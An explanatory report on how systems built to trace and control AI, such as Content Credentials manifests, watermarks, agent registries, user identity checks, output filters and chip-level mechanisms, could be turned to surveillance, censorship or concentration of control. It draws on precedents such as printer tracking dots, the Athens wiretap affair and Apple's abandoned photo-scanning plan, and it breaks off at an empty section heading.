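# How systems that trace and control AI can be misused

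## Which systems trace and control AI, and what counts as misuse?

Generative AI models produce text, pictures, sound and video that people often cannot tell from human work. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now act on the web for their users. Governments, companies and standards bodies have responded by building systems that trace where content came from, identify who uses AI, limit what models produce and monitor the chips they run on. The builders wanted to stop fraud, deepfakes (convincing fakes of real people) and dangerous uses of AI. Many of these systems are dual-use, meaning that someone can use them for harm with little or no change. For example, an official can find who made a real video by using the same log that helps an investigator trace a faked one.

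### Five families of systems

Provenance records and watermarks help people tell real media from synthetic media. Provenance is the recorded origin and editing history of a piece of content. The main open standard for it is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit body under the Linux Foundation. A camera or program that follows the standard attaches a signed record, called a manifest, which states how the file was made and whether AI was involved. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), 54 products from 31 companies had passed its conformance programme by May 2026. Taking a screenshot removes the manifest, so many companies add a watermark, a hidden pattern in the content that a detector with the right key can find. A watermark survives more copying and editing than a manifest but holds little data.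 Its payload, the information it carries, ranges from "made by this model" to a number that identifies a user. AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label* reports that new laws in the EU and California require some AI companies and camera makers to attach provenance data to what their products create.

A registry is a database that records content, models, agents, chips or users so that someone can look them up. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five existing approaches for agents. These registries mostly help one agent find another, learn what it can do and check its identity. Lawyers want registries so that there is somebody to hold responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises a proposal by Werbach in which basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. A fuller tier would record the agent's function,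 its responsible deployer and the data it may reach, and would offer the deployer legal protections in return. The EU already requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems to register. Content registries, called manifest stores, keep copies of manifests on a server in case a file loses its own.

Identity checks target people who use AI to do harm. A provider that knows only an email address has little power over a customer who runs scams with its model, and a banned customer can open another account. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 researchers and officials, describes user monitoring as a key part of "know-your-customer" approaches, a term borrowed from banking. It also warns that such monitoring can hinder people who test models for weaknesses in good faith. NIST, the US standards agency, is considering similar checks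 for AI agents. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), outlines a possible project to apply existing identity standards to them.

Filters and training methods restrict what a model produces. Their builders worry that a general-purpose model can help with a weapon as readily as with homework. A filter is a separate program that checks the user's request or the model's answer and blocks it if it falls into a forbidden category, such as questions about biological weapons. Filters are one kind of enforcement layer, which is any component that can block, alter or stop an AI system's operation. Training changes the model itself so that it declines certain requests or lacks the knowledge to meet them.

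Tracing and control can also be built into chips. Training an advanced model takes many specialised chips, which makes them a convenient place to monitor or stop the work. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in the chip or its firmware that reports on the chip's use or restricts it. The *Singapore Consensus* says such functions could show the owner of a data centre who is running what, where and how much, and could halt a job that fails an authentication check. They might also let countries verify an agreement on AI across borders. Engineering is still the main barrier to mechanisms that restrict use.

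### Hashes, keys and certificates

Content Credentials depend on a few pieces of cryptography that recur in schemes for identifying users, agents and chips.

A hash is a short number that software computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one pixel of a picture gives a different one, so two people can compare hashes instead of files. A soft hash, or fingerprint, stays nearly the same when someone resizes or lightly edits a picture, so services use it to search for near-copies.

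A digital signature ties a file to whoever vouched for it. The signer's software processes the file's hash with a signing key, a secret number that only the signer should hold, and anyone can check the result with a matching public key. The ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, explains that changing a single bit of the file makes the signature invalid. The signature cannot show whether a photograph depicts what its caption claims. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

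A public key does not show who holds it. That link comes from a certificate, a statement signed by a company called a certificate authority that the key belongs to a given holder. Web browsers use the same type of certificate to check websites. Checking software uses a trust list of the certificate issuers whose signatures it accepts as trusted. C2PA (2025) chose to run its own list instead of relying on those that already serve browsers and PDF files. A checker reports a manifest as "valid" if the signature and the file match, but as "trusted" only if the list covers the signer. A small newspaper with a certificate from an issuer not on the list can therefore do everything correctly and still not count as trusted.

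The manifest contains assertions (statements about the file), a claim that connects them to the signer, and a signature over the whole. Two assertions are required. One lists actions such as "created" or "edited", and the other uses a hash to bind the manifest to the file. The core standard leaves out personal identity to respect privacy, according to C2PA, but an extension allows an identity assertion that names a person or organisation.

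### Three harms and four routes to them

Surveillance here means using traces to learn who made, requested or looked at something when those people do not know about it or have no real choice. It is hard to separate from using them for protection. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a paradox in which accountability requires logs, user identifiers and watermarked sessions, but these may themselves be a form of surveillance.

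Censorship is using a filter, a label or a condition on publishing to suppress speech that people have a right to. National law is a poor measure of that right because a government can outlaw criticism of itself.

Concentration of control means that whoever holds the keys, lists and switches others depend on gains power. This can happen before anyone is watched or silenced. If chips need a licence to run, the issuer has power over every laboratory that uses them, even if it has never refused a licence.

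Any of these harms can begin with the operator, the company or body that runs the system. C2PA warns in its own assessment of possible harms that software complying with its standard may automatically add sensitive information to manifests and may hide that it has done so, deliberately or not. A government can also compel an honest operator to take part. The human rights group WITNESS, in a July 2026 report that Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes at length, imagines a law requiring journalists to register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. The standard would need no modification, and nothing in the infrastructure would distinguish this use from a legitimate one. Intruders can also cause harm. The attacks that Young and colleagues list include stealing signing certificates and inserting or deleting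 entries in a database of hashes.

The remaining route to misuse involves no bad intent. A regulator who wants accurate labels may require Content Credentials without understanding what information they carry. WITNESS considers this the more likely danger in the near term and writes that the result can be "functionally identical to deliberate misuse".

As evidence, WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design* describes seven adversarial scenarios. These show that the design permits a harm but don't measure how often it happens, and WITNESS supports provenance systems if they have safeguards. Distinguishing the routes to misuse is still worthwhile because they need different remedies. For example, better security keeps out a thief but does nothing against a court order, and a law against official abuse does not change a careless default setting.

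### One photograph from camera to social network

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture at a demonstration and later uses an AI tool to erase a litter bin from the edge of the picture. The camera is a Nikon Z6III, which supports Content Credentials. The photographer has requested a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and loaded it onto the camera. According to Nikon, the camera then adds equipment details and a digital signature to each picture.

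The editing program records the AI edit as an action, keeps the camera's manifest as an "ingredient" of a new one and signs the result. It may also record the photographer's prompt. The program usually contacts a time-stamp authority over the internet to prove when it signed, and the standard recommends that it also check with the certificate authority that the certificate is still valid. A copy of the manifest may go to a manifest store, with a watermark in the picture that points to it. The social network then reads the manifest and shows a label, though some networks discard the manifest on upload. Finally, a reader who doubts the picture runs it through a checking tool.

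| Party | What it could learn | What it could block |
|---|---|---|
| Camera maker | Which account asked for a certificate | New certificates, and existing ones by revoking them |
| AI editing service | The picture before and after, the prompt, the account | The edit, through a filter |
| Time-stamp and certificate authorities | When a signing request came in, and from which network address | The time stamp or certificate that the signature needs |
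| Manifest store | The manifest, older versions of it, who looks it up | Recovery of the record once the file has lost it |
| Keeper of the trust list | Which authorities want recognition | The "trusted" result |
| Social network | The uploader's account and whatever the manifest contains | The post, its reach, or the label |
| Checking service | Who checked which picture, from where and when | An accurate answer |

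The design makes these powers possible, but several of them depend on settings. An editing program that runs entirely on the photographer's laptop sends no picture to anybody, and a checking tool that works offline leaves no log of readers. No one party sees the whole path unless a single company fills several of the roles or an authority demands the records from each party. When the software does make outside requests, the people concerned may never find out. Techdirt quotes WITNESS's finding that the C2PA specifications contain no consent mechanism for these requests and no duty to disclose them.

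### Flaws and misuse

In September 2025 Adam Horshack, a contributor to the website Nikon Rumors, got a Nikon Z6III camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he converted the picture into Nikon's own file format, grafted it onto a file from a second camera and used the multiple-exposure mode to get it signed. The camera signed a picture that its designers meant it to reject, which is a flaw that engineers can try to repair.

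Misuse does not require any such failure. In one of WITNESS's scenarios, a documentary filmmaker's editing software asks for her name, email address and country when she installs it. By default, the program attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the option to turn this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened. She sends a clip to a press freedom organisation, intending to stay anonymous, but the file includes her name. Every signature in the file is correct, so the remedy is to change the default or restrict what the software may collect, not to fix the cryptography. C2PA covers security threats and harms in separate documents, and in the one on harms it concedes that its privacy features do not rule out misuse by state actors.

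The litter bin case is less clear-cut. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who makes a trivial edit to a genuine photograph with an AI tool, so that its record accurately states that AI modified it. If a network shows only the label "AI-modified", viewers may dismiss a real event as a fake. If it shows the original and marks where the edit was made, they can judge for themselves. The signature and the watermark both work correctly in this attack, but the display can mislead viewers. The photographer at the demonstration produced the same kind of record by accident, and an official who wants to discredit the picture only has to point to the label.

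Repairing a flaw can require a power that can also be misused. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon responded to Horshack's discovery by pausing its service and announcing that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. That was reasonable, because nobody could rely on the signatures any longer, but it also withdrew the certificates of photographers who had done nothing wrong. If a government ordered Nikon to revoke only the certificates of one newspaper's staff, the mechanism would work as intended, and the newspaper could no longer prove that its new pictures came from its cameras.

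## Why might a system built for safety end up serving surveillance or control?

Critics of AI tracing and control systems often rely on one general argument, and most of their evidence comes from older technology such as printers, telephone exchanges and messaging apps. The argument does not assume that anybody built the system in bad faith. It has four premises:

1. The system creates a capability that did not exist before, such as finding the author of an anonymous file.
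2. The capability does not depend on its operator's motives. It works equally well for whoever controls it.
3. Over time, more people gain access to the capability, or its operators use it for more purposes.
4. The people affected cannot easily see this happening or undo it.

If the premises hold, building the system makes surveillance or control more likely, even if its builders are honest. This is a claim about probability, so one scandal cannot prove it. If one of the premises fails, for example because users can see the tracing and switch it off, the system is much less worrying.

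### Printer dots and a new capability

Many colour laser printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to every page. The original purpose was to defeat counterfeiters, according to The Recycler's *German researchers can evade printer security dots* (2018). TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) reports that the dots identify the printer's manufacturer and serial number and the date and time of printing. Two of the university's computer scientists examined 1,286 prints from 141 printers and found pattern types that nobody had described before. Sophos News (2018) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, obtained government documents suggesting that all major manufacturers may have agreed to embed some kind of tracking code.

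The dots let investigators read a printer's serial number straight off a page, which they could not do before. However, they could already trace some pages in other ways. Sophos News mentions methods that compare the halftone patterns of prints or look for slight geometric differences between them. These methods take more work and usually need a suspect printer for comparison. The premise about a new capability is therefore safer if it says only that the system makes something possible or much easier.

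The best-known case involving the dots is that of Reality Winner, a contractor at a US intelligence facility in Georgia. In May 2017 Winner printed a Top Secret report and mailed it to the news outlet The Intercept. The Intercept published images of the pages with the dots still on them, and security researchers soon decoded the printing date. Many people concluded that the dots had given Winner away.

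The court record describes investigators identifying Winner by other means. In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Justin Garrick (2017) wrote that the news outlet had given the intelligence agency a copy of the document. Creases in the copy suggested that somebody had printed the report and carried it out by hand. The agency's internal audit found that six people had printed it, and a check of their desk computers showed that only Winner had been in e-mail contact with the outlet. Winner confessed when Garrick visited on 3 June. Garrick never mentions tracking dots, but he states that the affidavit leaves out some of what he knew, so investigators may have read the dots too. Fortune (2017) judged the traces on the work computers a far bigger giveaway than the dots.

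The Winner case is therefore weak evidence about printer dots, but better evidence about ordinary office logs. The agency's print records narrowed the anonymity set (the group of people who could have produced the trace) to six, and the e-mail check narrowed it to one. People also disagree about whether this was misuse at all, since the agency used its audit for its intended purpose, to find an employee who had removed secrets.

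### Wiretap systems in the wrong hands

Telephone companies in most countries can tap a customer's line when the police bring a warrant. Equipment makers build this function, called lawful interception, into the exchanges. Intruders have taken over such systems more than once, so they are a good test of whether what a system can do depends on the motives of its operator.

*The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reports that a software upgrade to Vodafone Greece's Ericsson exchanges in early 2003 included a subsystem that copies calls. Vodafone had not bought the companion program for entering and recording warrants. Its exchanges could therefore tap phones but lacked the tool that would have shown who had asked for a tap.

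In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, somebody installed rogue software on the exchanges. It used the dormant subsystem to copy calls on about 100 phones to other mobile phones. The targets included the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, and members of civil rights and peace groups. An auditor with the full Ericsson product could have compared the active taps with the warrants and found those without one. The intruders kept their list of numbers in a separate part of the exchange's memory. They also altered the exchange so that typing six spaces after a harmless command switched off its transaction log.

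Nobody noticed the intrusion until January 2005, when the intruders updated their software and text messages stopped arriving. Vodafone immediately removed the software, which probably warned the intruders, and later lost access logs in a server upgrade. Prevelakis and Spinellis, writing in 2007, could not say who was responsible. A Greek prosecutor later issued an arrest warrant for an alleged CIA agent, according to a report listed by the podcast Darknet Diaries.

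In a larger case, the FBI and CISA, the US cyber security agency, jointly announced in 2024 that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers stole call records and intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests. The group, known as Salt Typhoon, reached at least nine US companies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025).

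The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), passed in 1994, makes US telephone companies build their networks so that the police can tap them. This gave the hackers a valuable target, because the wiretap systems held information about whom the US authorities were watching. Some critics blame the law for these intrusions, but Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) quotes a senior FBI official who said that the wiretap systems were not necessarily the way in. At two of the companies, the hackers were exploring other parts of the network before they moved to the CALEA system.

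The FBI has since lost similar data. In February 2026 it found abnormal activity in a system that stores records of whom its targets communicate with. The intruders probably obtained targets' phone numbers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026), which could not confirm a suspected link to China. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the system also holds personal information about the subjects of investigations. A foreign intelligence service with such a list could warn or withdraw its agents, so this misuse of a surveillance system harms the police as well as the people they watch.

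These cases support the premise about motives well. The Athens exchanges copied calls for people who had no warrant, just as they would have for a court. How much damage follows depends partly on safeguards. Spinellis reports in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that the cryptographer Matt Blaze sees the Athens case as evidence that interception interfaces become attractive targets. Another security researcher, Steven Bellovin, agrees but also stresses logging and proper procedure, both of which Spinellis found badly lacking at Vodafone.

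### Function creep

Function creep is the spread of a system from its original purpose to others, and it can happen openly. CALEA, a 1994 US law, at first required telephone companies to make their networks capable of being wiretapped. In 2005 the US Federal Communications Commission extended it to broadband providers and many internet telephone services, and a court upheld the decision. But the people who accepted the requirement for telephones in 1994 had not agreed to it for the internet.

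Demands on a system can also widen before anyone has built it. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) examines client-side scanning, in which software on a phone or computer searches a user's files and reports what it finds. Its 14 authors, all specialists in computer security or cryptography, note that the US, Britain and their closest intelligence partners had argued for such scanning to find images of child sexual abuse. The European Union had already added terrorism and organised crime to the intended targets.

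India has gone further and written a new purpose into law. WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Rules the government issued in February 2021 require large messaging services to be able to identify the "first originator" of a message when a court or an authorised official orders it. An order must concern serious matters such as state security, public order or sexual offences, and officials may not issue one if a less intrusive method would work. The service does not have to hand over the content of messages. Still, "public order" is a broad category, and PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* warns that the requirement may harm privacy.

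Nobody knows in advance which message the police will ask about, so a service has to keep some trace of all of them. WhatsApp has compared this to keeping "a fingerprint of every single message sent", according to IAPP's *WhatsApp sues Indian government over IT rules*. A service could store a hash of each message with the sender's account and the time. When the police presented a message, the company would compute its hash and look for the earliest match. An offender could defeat this by changing one character, because the hashes would no longer match. The earliest match might also be someone who had only copied the text from a website. The method would therefore collect records on every user and mostly catch careless ones.

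WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in 2021. At a hearing in April 2024, the judges asked whether any other country had considered the issue, and WhatsApp's lawyer replied that no such rule existed anywhere else, according to Udayavani's *Delhi HC adjourns hearing on Facebook, WhatsApp pleas challenging IT rules* (2024). On 8 January 2026, the court moved the whole batch of cases, including WhatsApp's, to a different bench (*Foundation for Independent Journalism & Ors. versus Union of India & Anr*). The challenge was still pending in August 2026, according to Naregal's *Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-To-End Encryption?* (2026).

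Naregal looks for an answer in *Podchasov v. Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights held in 2024 that Russia had violated the right to private life by requiring the messaging service Telegram to be able to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages. The judgment does not bind Indian courts. For now, the Indian case shows that a government demanded tracing, but not whether the demand is lawful or how officials would use the power.

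These cases are reasonable evidence that a system's purpose can widen, but poor evidence of how often that happens. The American extension took effect, the European one was a proposal, and the Indian rule is under challenge.

### Two systems that opponents stopped

The premise that people cannot see or undo such systems fits the Athens and printer cases. The people under surveillance in Athens had no way to notice it, and few printer owners know about the pattern, which is invisible to the naked eye. The premise fits two other systems badly, because opponents learned of them early and stopped them.

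In April 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so police with a warrant could obtain both halves and listen in. To allow this, each chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field at the start of a call. The block contained the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key, and a checksum (a short number used to detect errors). The receiving chip would not decrypt the call if the checksum was wrong.

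In 1994 Matt Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed how to get around the Clipper chip's provision for police access. The checksum was only 16 bits long, so it had 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, usually in under an hour, and then make encrypted calls that the police could not decrypt. This made it doubtful that the chip would help catch criminals. Civil liberties groups also objected to the government holding the keys, and foreign customers had little reason to buy the chip. The government gave up on it within a few years. Abelson and colleagues write that most democratic countries had effectively abandoned such proposals by the end of the century.

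Apple proposed a more careful design in August 2021. An iPhone would compute a perceptual hash, a kind of soft hash, of each photo being uploaded to Apple's iCloud storage and compare it with a list of hashes of known child abuse images. Apple would learn nothing about an account until it had roughly 30 matches. An employee would then review the pictures and report real cases. Apple would include a hash in the list only if child protection organisations in at least two countries had supplied it, so that no single government could add other pictures. Users could avoid the scan by not backing up their photos to iCloud.

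Apple wanted to address a serious problem. Facebook alone had reported more than 20 million suspected cases of child abuse material in the previous year. Abelson and colleagues cite that figure but still concluded that Apple's plan was dangerous, for reasons that apply to many other enforcement layers. The software compares photos with whatever list it receives, so it would flag a protest poster as readily as an abuse image if the poster were on the list. Outsiders cannot easily check the list because possessing the images is itself a crime in many countries. Only policy therefore limits what the system is used for, and a government can change policy. Abelson and colleagues point out that the EU, Britain and Australia already had laws that would let them order companies to retarget existing scanning tools.

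Besides governments with legal authority, Abelson and colleagues consider abuse by corrupt officials, dishonest employees, hackers and people close to the victim, such as a violent partner with access to the phone. Scanning on the device could reach notes and pictures that would never have left it, whereas scanning on a company's server exposes only what a user has chosen to share or store there.

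Defenders could answer that Apple had promised to refuse any request to widen the list, and that the scan covered only photos being uploaded to its servers. Apple postponed the plan, then dropped it in December 2022. The following year, it repeated one of its critics' arguments, telling a child safety group that scanning for one type of content opens the door to bulk surveillance.

The US government and Apple both described their designs in public before most people had to use them. This gave outside experts time to find the problems and customers time to object. The premise that people cannot see or undo a system is therefore strongest for systems that operators introduce quietly, and for parts that stay secret after the rest of a system is public, such as a list of hashes.

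### When is a slippery-slope argument sound?

Critics of Apple's plan argued partly that scanning for abuse images might be acceptable in itself but would lead to scanning for dissent. Philosophy textbooks often call such slippery-slope arguments fallacies. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh disagreed in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He defines a slippery slope broadly, as any case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a decision you oppose. Whether this happens is a factual question, and the way to answer it is to look for a mechanism linking the two decisions.

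The simplest reason is that a safety system can lower the cost of adding surveillance later. Volokh gives the example of a city that installs street cameras that do not record, which residents accept. Adding recording and face recognition later costs far less than building the whole system at once, so a council that would have rejected the full system may approve the addition. Scanning software on a phone works in the same way. Before Apple wrote its software, a government would have had to order the company to invent a search tool. Once the software existed, a government could order Apple to add items to the list it searches for.

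Other mechanisms depend on people's attitudes and their desire for consistency. Some voters take the existence of a law as evidence that what it allows is acceptable, so passing one measure reduces opposition to the next. Courts and legislators also like to treat similar cases alike. Abelson and colleagues expect this to happen with scanning. Once phones can block abuse images, courts may order that phones also block intimate pictures shared without consent, and copyright owners may then ask for the same help. Volokh also describes small steps that nobody finds worth fighting, and rules that are easy to evade, which creates pressure for stricter enforcement. A law requiring labels on AI content might create such pressure if people routinely removed the labels.

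Volokh's approach also shows that many slippery-slope claims don't explain how one step would lead to the next. In 2026 India put pressure on WhatsApp over its usernames feature. *India's tussle with WhatsApp over usernames could set a bad precedent* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reports experts' warnings that giving in could encourage copycat demands around the world. This is plausible because other governments would know that the company can comply and would find it harder to believe a refusal. The warning needs this explanation, because a resemblance between two demands doesn't show that one would lead to the other.

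A measure can be worth adopting even if it makes a later harm more likely. If it has a benefit *b* and raises the probability of a later harm *h* from *p₀* to *p₁*, the added risk is a sufficient reason to reject it only when (*p₁* − *p₀*) × *h* is greater than *b*. Suppose a national registry of AI users would raise the chance of political surveillance from 10% to 12%. Only the two additional percentage points count against the registry, because the 10% risk existed without it. A first step can also make the next one less likely. Some people hoped that Apple's plan to find abuse images on phones would have this effect by giving the company a better answer to governments that wanted to ban end-to-end encryption altogether.

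### Could some dangers justify extensive monitoring?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the strongest argument on the other side in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one may be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. For example, he imagines that physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen from common materials. Governments could not have kept the method secret forever, and some people would have used it.

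If one person in a million would use such a weapon, a world of eight billion people contains about 8,000 who would. Punishing them afterwards is useless if each can destroy a city, and stopping 99% of them still leaves 80. Bostrom concludes that a civilisation facing this kind of technology could survive only with extremely effective preventive policing. He sketches a possible system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software watches the feeds for signs of danger, and officers respond to the alerts.

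Bostrom argued that this system might be one of the things needed if some technology yet to be invented would destroy civilization by default, but he did not recommend building it now. He conceded that even preparing such a system creates a risk of tyranny. To reduce that risk, he suggested requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system and showing each official only the information needed for a decision.

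The main reply is that tyranny could also be permanent. The economist Bryan Caplan set out the reasoning in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), before Bostrom's paper appeared. He argued that past totalitarian regimes weakened when new leaders lost faith in the system, and when citizens and officials could see that freer countries were doing better. A world government would have no freer neighbours, and good surveillance would help it find doubters before they rose to power. Caplan guessed there is a 5% chance that such a regime will appear within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. The estimate does not have to be precise to matter, because a dystopia from which humanity could never recover would be, as the philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020), an existential catastrophe in the same sense as extinction.

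If both outcomes are irreversible, the choice depends on how likely each is and on how much monitoring reduces one and increases the other. Nobody can estimate these well. Bostrom's example was imaginary, and nobody knows whether a technology so destructive and so easy to use exists. But a society that waits for proof may get it too late to act.

The argument also justifies less monitoring than people sometimes assume, because it applies only where monitoring could prevent a catastrophe and nothing milder would do. It might justify checks on customers who ask an AI model for help with dangerous viruses, but not a scheme that records who edited a holiday photograph, however useful that scheme is against fraud. In many cases, governments can monitor scarce materials or equipment instead of people, which would give much of the protection with less of the danger.

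### The marginal test

Governments that want to repress people already have phone records, cameras, informers and courts, so it is useful to ask how much any new system adds to what a repressive actor can already do. The precedents differ in how much they added.

| System | What an abuser could do without it | What it added or would add |
|---|---|---|
| Printer dots | Compare prints, or check an office's print logs | A serial number and a time, readable from the page |
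| Tapping function at Vodafone Greece | Break into the exchange, then write code to copy calls | Ready-made call copying |
| US interception systems | Steal call records from other parts of the network | Information about whom the authorities were watching |
| India's first-originator rule | Seize phones and follow a message back one sender at a time | A quick search, based on records about every user |
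| Apple's photo scan | Obtain a suspect's iCloud photos with a court order | A search of everyone's uploaded photos, without a suspect |

A tracing system adds most to surveillance when it replaces a laborious search for one person with a quick search of everyone. Police who have to seize one phone after another will do it to solve a murder, but probably not to find who made a joke about a minister. A lookup that takes seconds removes this limit, even though it gives police the same fact.

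How much power such a system adds also depends on how much its user already has. A state with complete control over its telephone companies gains little from a law like India's, while a state whose courts and companies resist it may gain a lot. A foreign intruder starts with less power than either, which is why the US interception systems were such a valuable target. The same is true in the dispute over AI chips, where a remote switch may add little to a government's power over laboratories at home but much more to its power over laboratories abroad.

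Defenders of a new system can abuse the marginal test by saying, correctly, that each addition changes little, even though the additions together change a great deal. This is Volokh's mechanism of small steps. The remedy is to measure a proposal against both the present and an earlier date, such as the year before the first system of its kind was introduced.

### Precedents chosen because they went wrong

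Writers remember Athens and Salt Typhoon because the interception systems in those cases failed. Many other telephone networks contain interception functions, and most have never produced a public scandal. Studying only the failures can't show how common they are. To estimate how often safety systems end up serving surveillance, a researcher would need to choose comparable systems without regard to their outcomes and follow each one for years.

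The public record also leaves out abuse that stays secret. Investigators discovered the Athens taps because of a faulty software update, and a more careful intruder might have listened for much longer. So the record understates the total number of failures, even though it exaggerates their share among the systems people discuss, and nobody knows how large either error is.

A few failures can show that a harm is possible and how it happens. The Athens case proves that intruders can use a lawful wiretapping function without leaving entries in its log, and engineers can act on this without knowing how common such attacks are. The cases give much less support to predictions that a particular system will be abused, or to the claim that safety systems in general become tools of control.

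How far a precedent applies to an AI system depends on which features the two share. The wiretap systems held sensitive information in one place, and the people it described could not inspect it. A watermark that identifies users through a company's private database has the same features. A manifest that a photographer can open, read and delete before publishing a picture has fewer of them, although it may still reveal a name to anyone who receives the file.

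## How can a record of where a photo or video came from expose its maker?

Suppose a nurse photographs mould in a hospital kitchen and wants to send the picture to a newspaper anonymously. Her phone supports Content Credentials, so it attaches a manifest, which is a record of where the picture came from. Even if she has not typed her name, the manifest may lead back to her, depending on what the phone writes into the file, how it signs the file and which servers it contacts.

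### What goes into the file

Version 2.3 of the C2PA technical specification describes the process (C2PA, 2026). The phone's software starts by collecting assertions. In the specification's sample photograph, these include details of the camera, its GPS location, a thumbnail (a small preview of the picture) and the hash that binds the manifest to the file. Ordinary phone photos often contain a location too, but anyone can edit it, and the nurse could say that somebody had. That denial is much harder to believe if the phone has signed the location.

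The software then lists the assertions in the claim. It adds an identifier unique to this version of the picture and the name of the program that made the manifest. The program's name is required, but its version number and the operating system are optional. The name of a program used by only a few dozen people reveals much more about the picture's maker than the name of a camera app used by millions.

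Editing the picture usually adds a new manifest to the file and keeps the phone's original one. If the nurse crops out a colleague, the thumbnail in the phone's manifest may still show the colleague. The editing program can redact the thumbnail, but the standard does not let it redact the list of editing actions.

Readers of the newspaper would probably see only a short label. In the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a technical review from September 2025, Kaye and Dixon point out that companies handling the file can read far more. By design, every system that takes part in the chain can access all unredacted metadata.

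### Adding a name

In version 2.0, released in January 2024, C2PA removed assertions about identified people from its core standard to separate the record of how a file was made from who made it. According to the World Privacy Forum, a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), formed a month later, partly to develop an extension for identity. The extension's identity assertion lets a person or organisation prove that they control an identity and state their role in making the file.

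This can involve an intermediary called an identity claims aggregator, which works as follows:

1. The aggregator collects claims about a person from sources such as social networks and companies that check identity documents. It verifies each claim.
2. When the person finishes a picture in a compatible program, the aggregator creates a credential for that particular file. The credential lists the verified identities and the time of verification.
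3. The program places the credential in the manifest.

The identities may come from a driving licence or another government document, a professional body, a social media account or a digital wallet. Anyone who opens the manifest can read the names or account details in it. The aggregator can learn more than any one reader, because it takes part in every signing and could keep a list of all the files a person has signed this way. It can also combine several identities, so a blogger who attaches both a legal name and a pseudonymous account to one picture publishes the connection between them.

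The nurse would leave the identity assertion out. Her phone still has to sign the manifest, however, and the signature comes with a certificate.

### What the certificate gives away

The certificate used to sign a photo or video does not have to name the maker. It may identify only a phone model or an app, because C2PA's trust list covers issuers that certify hardware and software. But each certificate has unique features, including a serial number and a public key. Paquin (2026) explains in *Privacy for C2PA signers* that these link all the files someone signs with the same certificate, even if nobody knows who the signer is.

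If the nurse's phone signed every photo with the same certificate, anyone could use that certificate to match the kitchen photograph to the holiday pictures she posts under her own name. This works only if the newspaper and the social network both leave the manifests in place, but it doesn't require a court order or access to a private database.

Google avoids this problem on its Pixel 10 phones by using a new certificate for each picture. This stops outsiders from linking two pictures through their certificates, but the issuer can still recognise every certificate it has issued. Whether it can connect a certificate to a person depends on what it recorded when issuing it. A photographer could use a more private identity assertion to prove only that she works for a news agency, but Paquin warns that the certificate in the compulsory signature could still make her traceable. Hiding the signer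 from the issuer as well would require different cryptography, which so far exists only as a prototype.

### Requests to other servers

When the phone signs a photo or video, it may send two requests over the internet, one to check its certificate and one to get a time stamp. C2PA recommends both requests but doesn't require them.

The phone checks the certificate with its issuer just before signing, and stores the answer in the manifest. The issuer learns that the holder of a particular certificate is about to sign something, and from which network address, but it does not receive the picture.

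The time stamp matters because a manifest without one stops being valid when the certificate expires. To get a time stamp, the phone sends the authority a hash calculated from the signature. The authority adds the time, signs the result and returns it, and the phone puts the reply in the file. The authority never sees the picture and cannot work out what it shows from the hash. But if the authority has kept a log, and the newspaper later publishes the picture with its manifest, the authority can look up the same hash. The log entry may include the network address that the request came from. Police who obtained the log could trace a published photograph to the hospital's wireless network, or to the nurse's home, without breaking any encryption.

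The nurse can avoid this if her phone signs offline. Somebody else can add a time stamp later in an extra manifest. If the newspaper does so, the authority's log will contain the newspaper's address instead of hers.

Checking a picture can also leave logs. If the manifest lacks a valid time stamp or a stored record of the certificate's status, the checking software may query the certificate's issuer. C2PA made this query optional because it can reveal which file somebody is checking. One-use certificates would make the query more revealing, since each certificate would identify a single picture. The software may also need to fetch the manifest from a web address, and the server at that address receives the request.

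Most of these logs concern readers, but the maker may be one of those readers. If the nurse checks her own picture before sending it, her request may be the first anyone makes about it.

### Copies on servers

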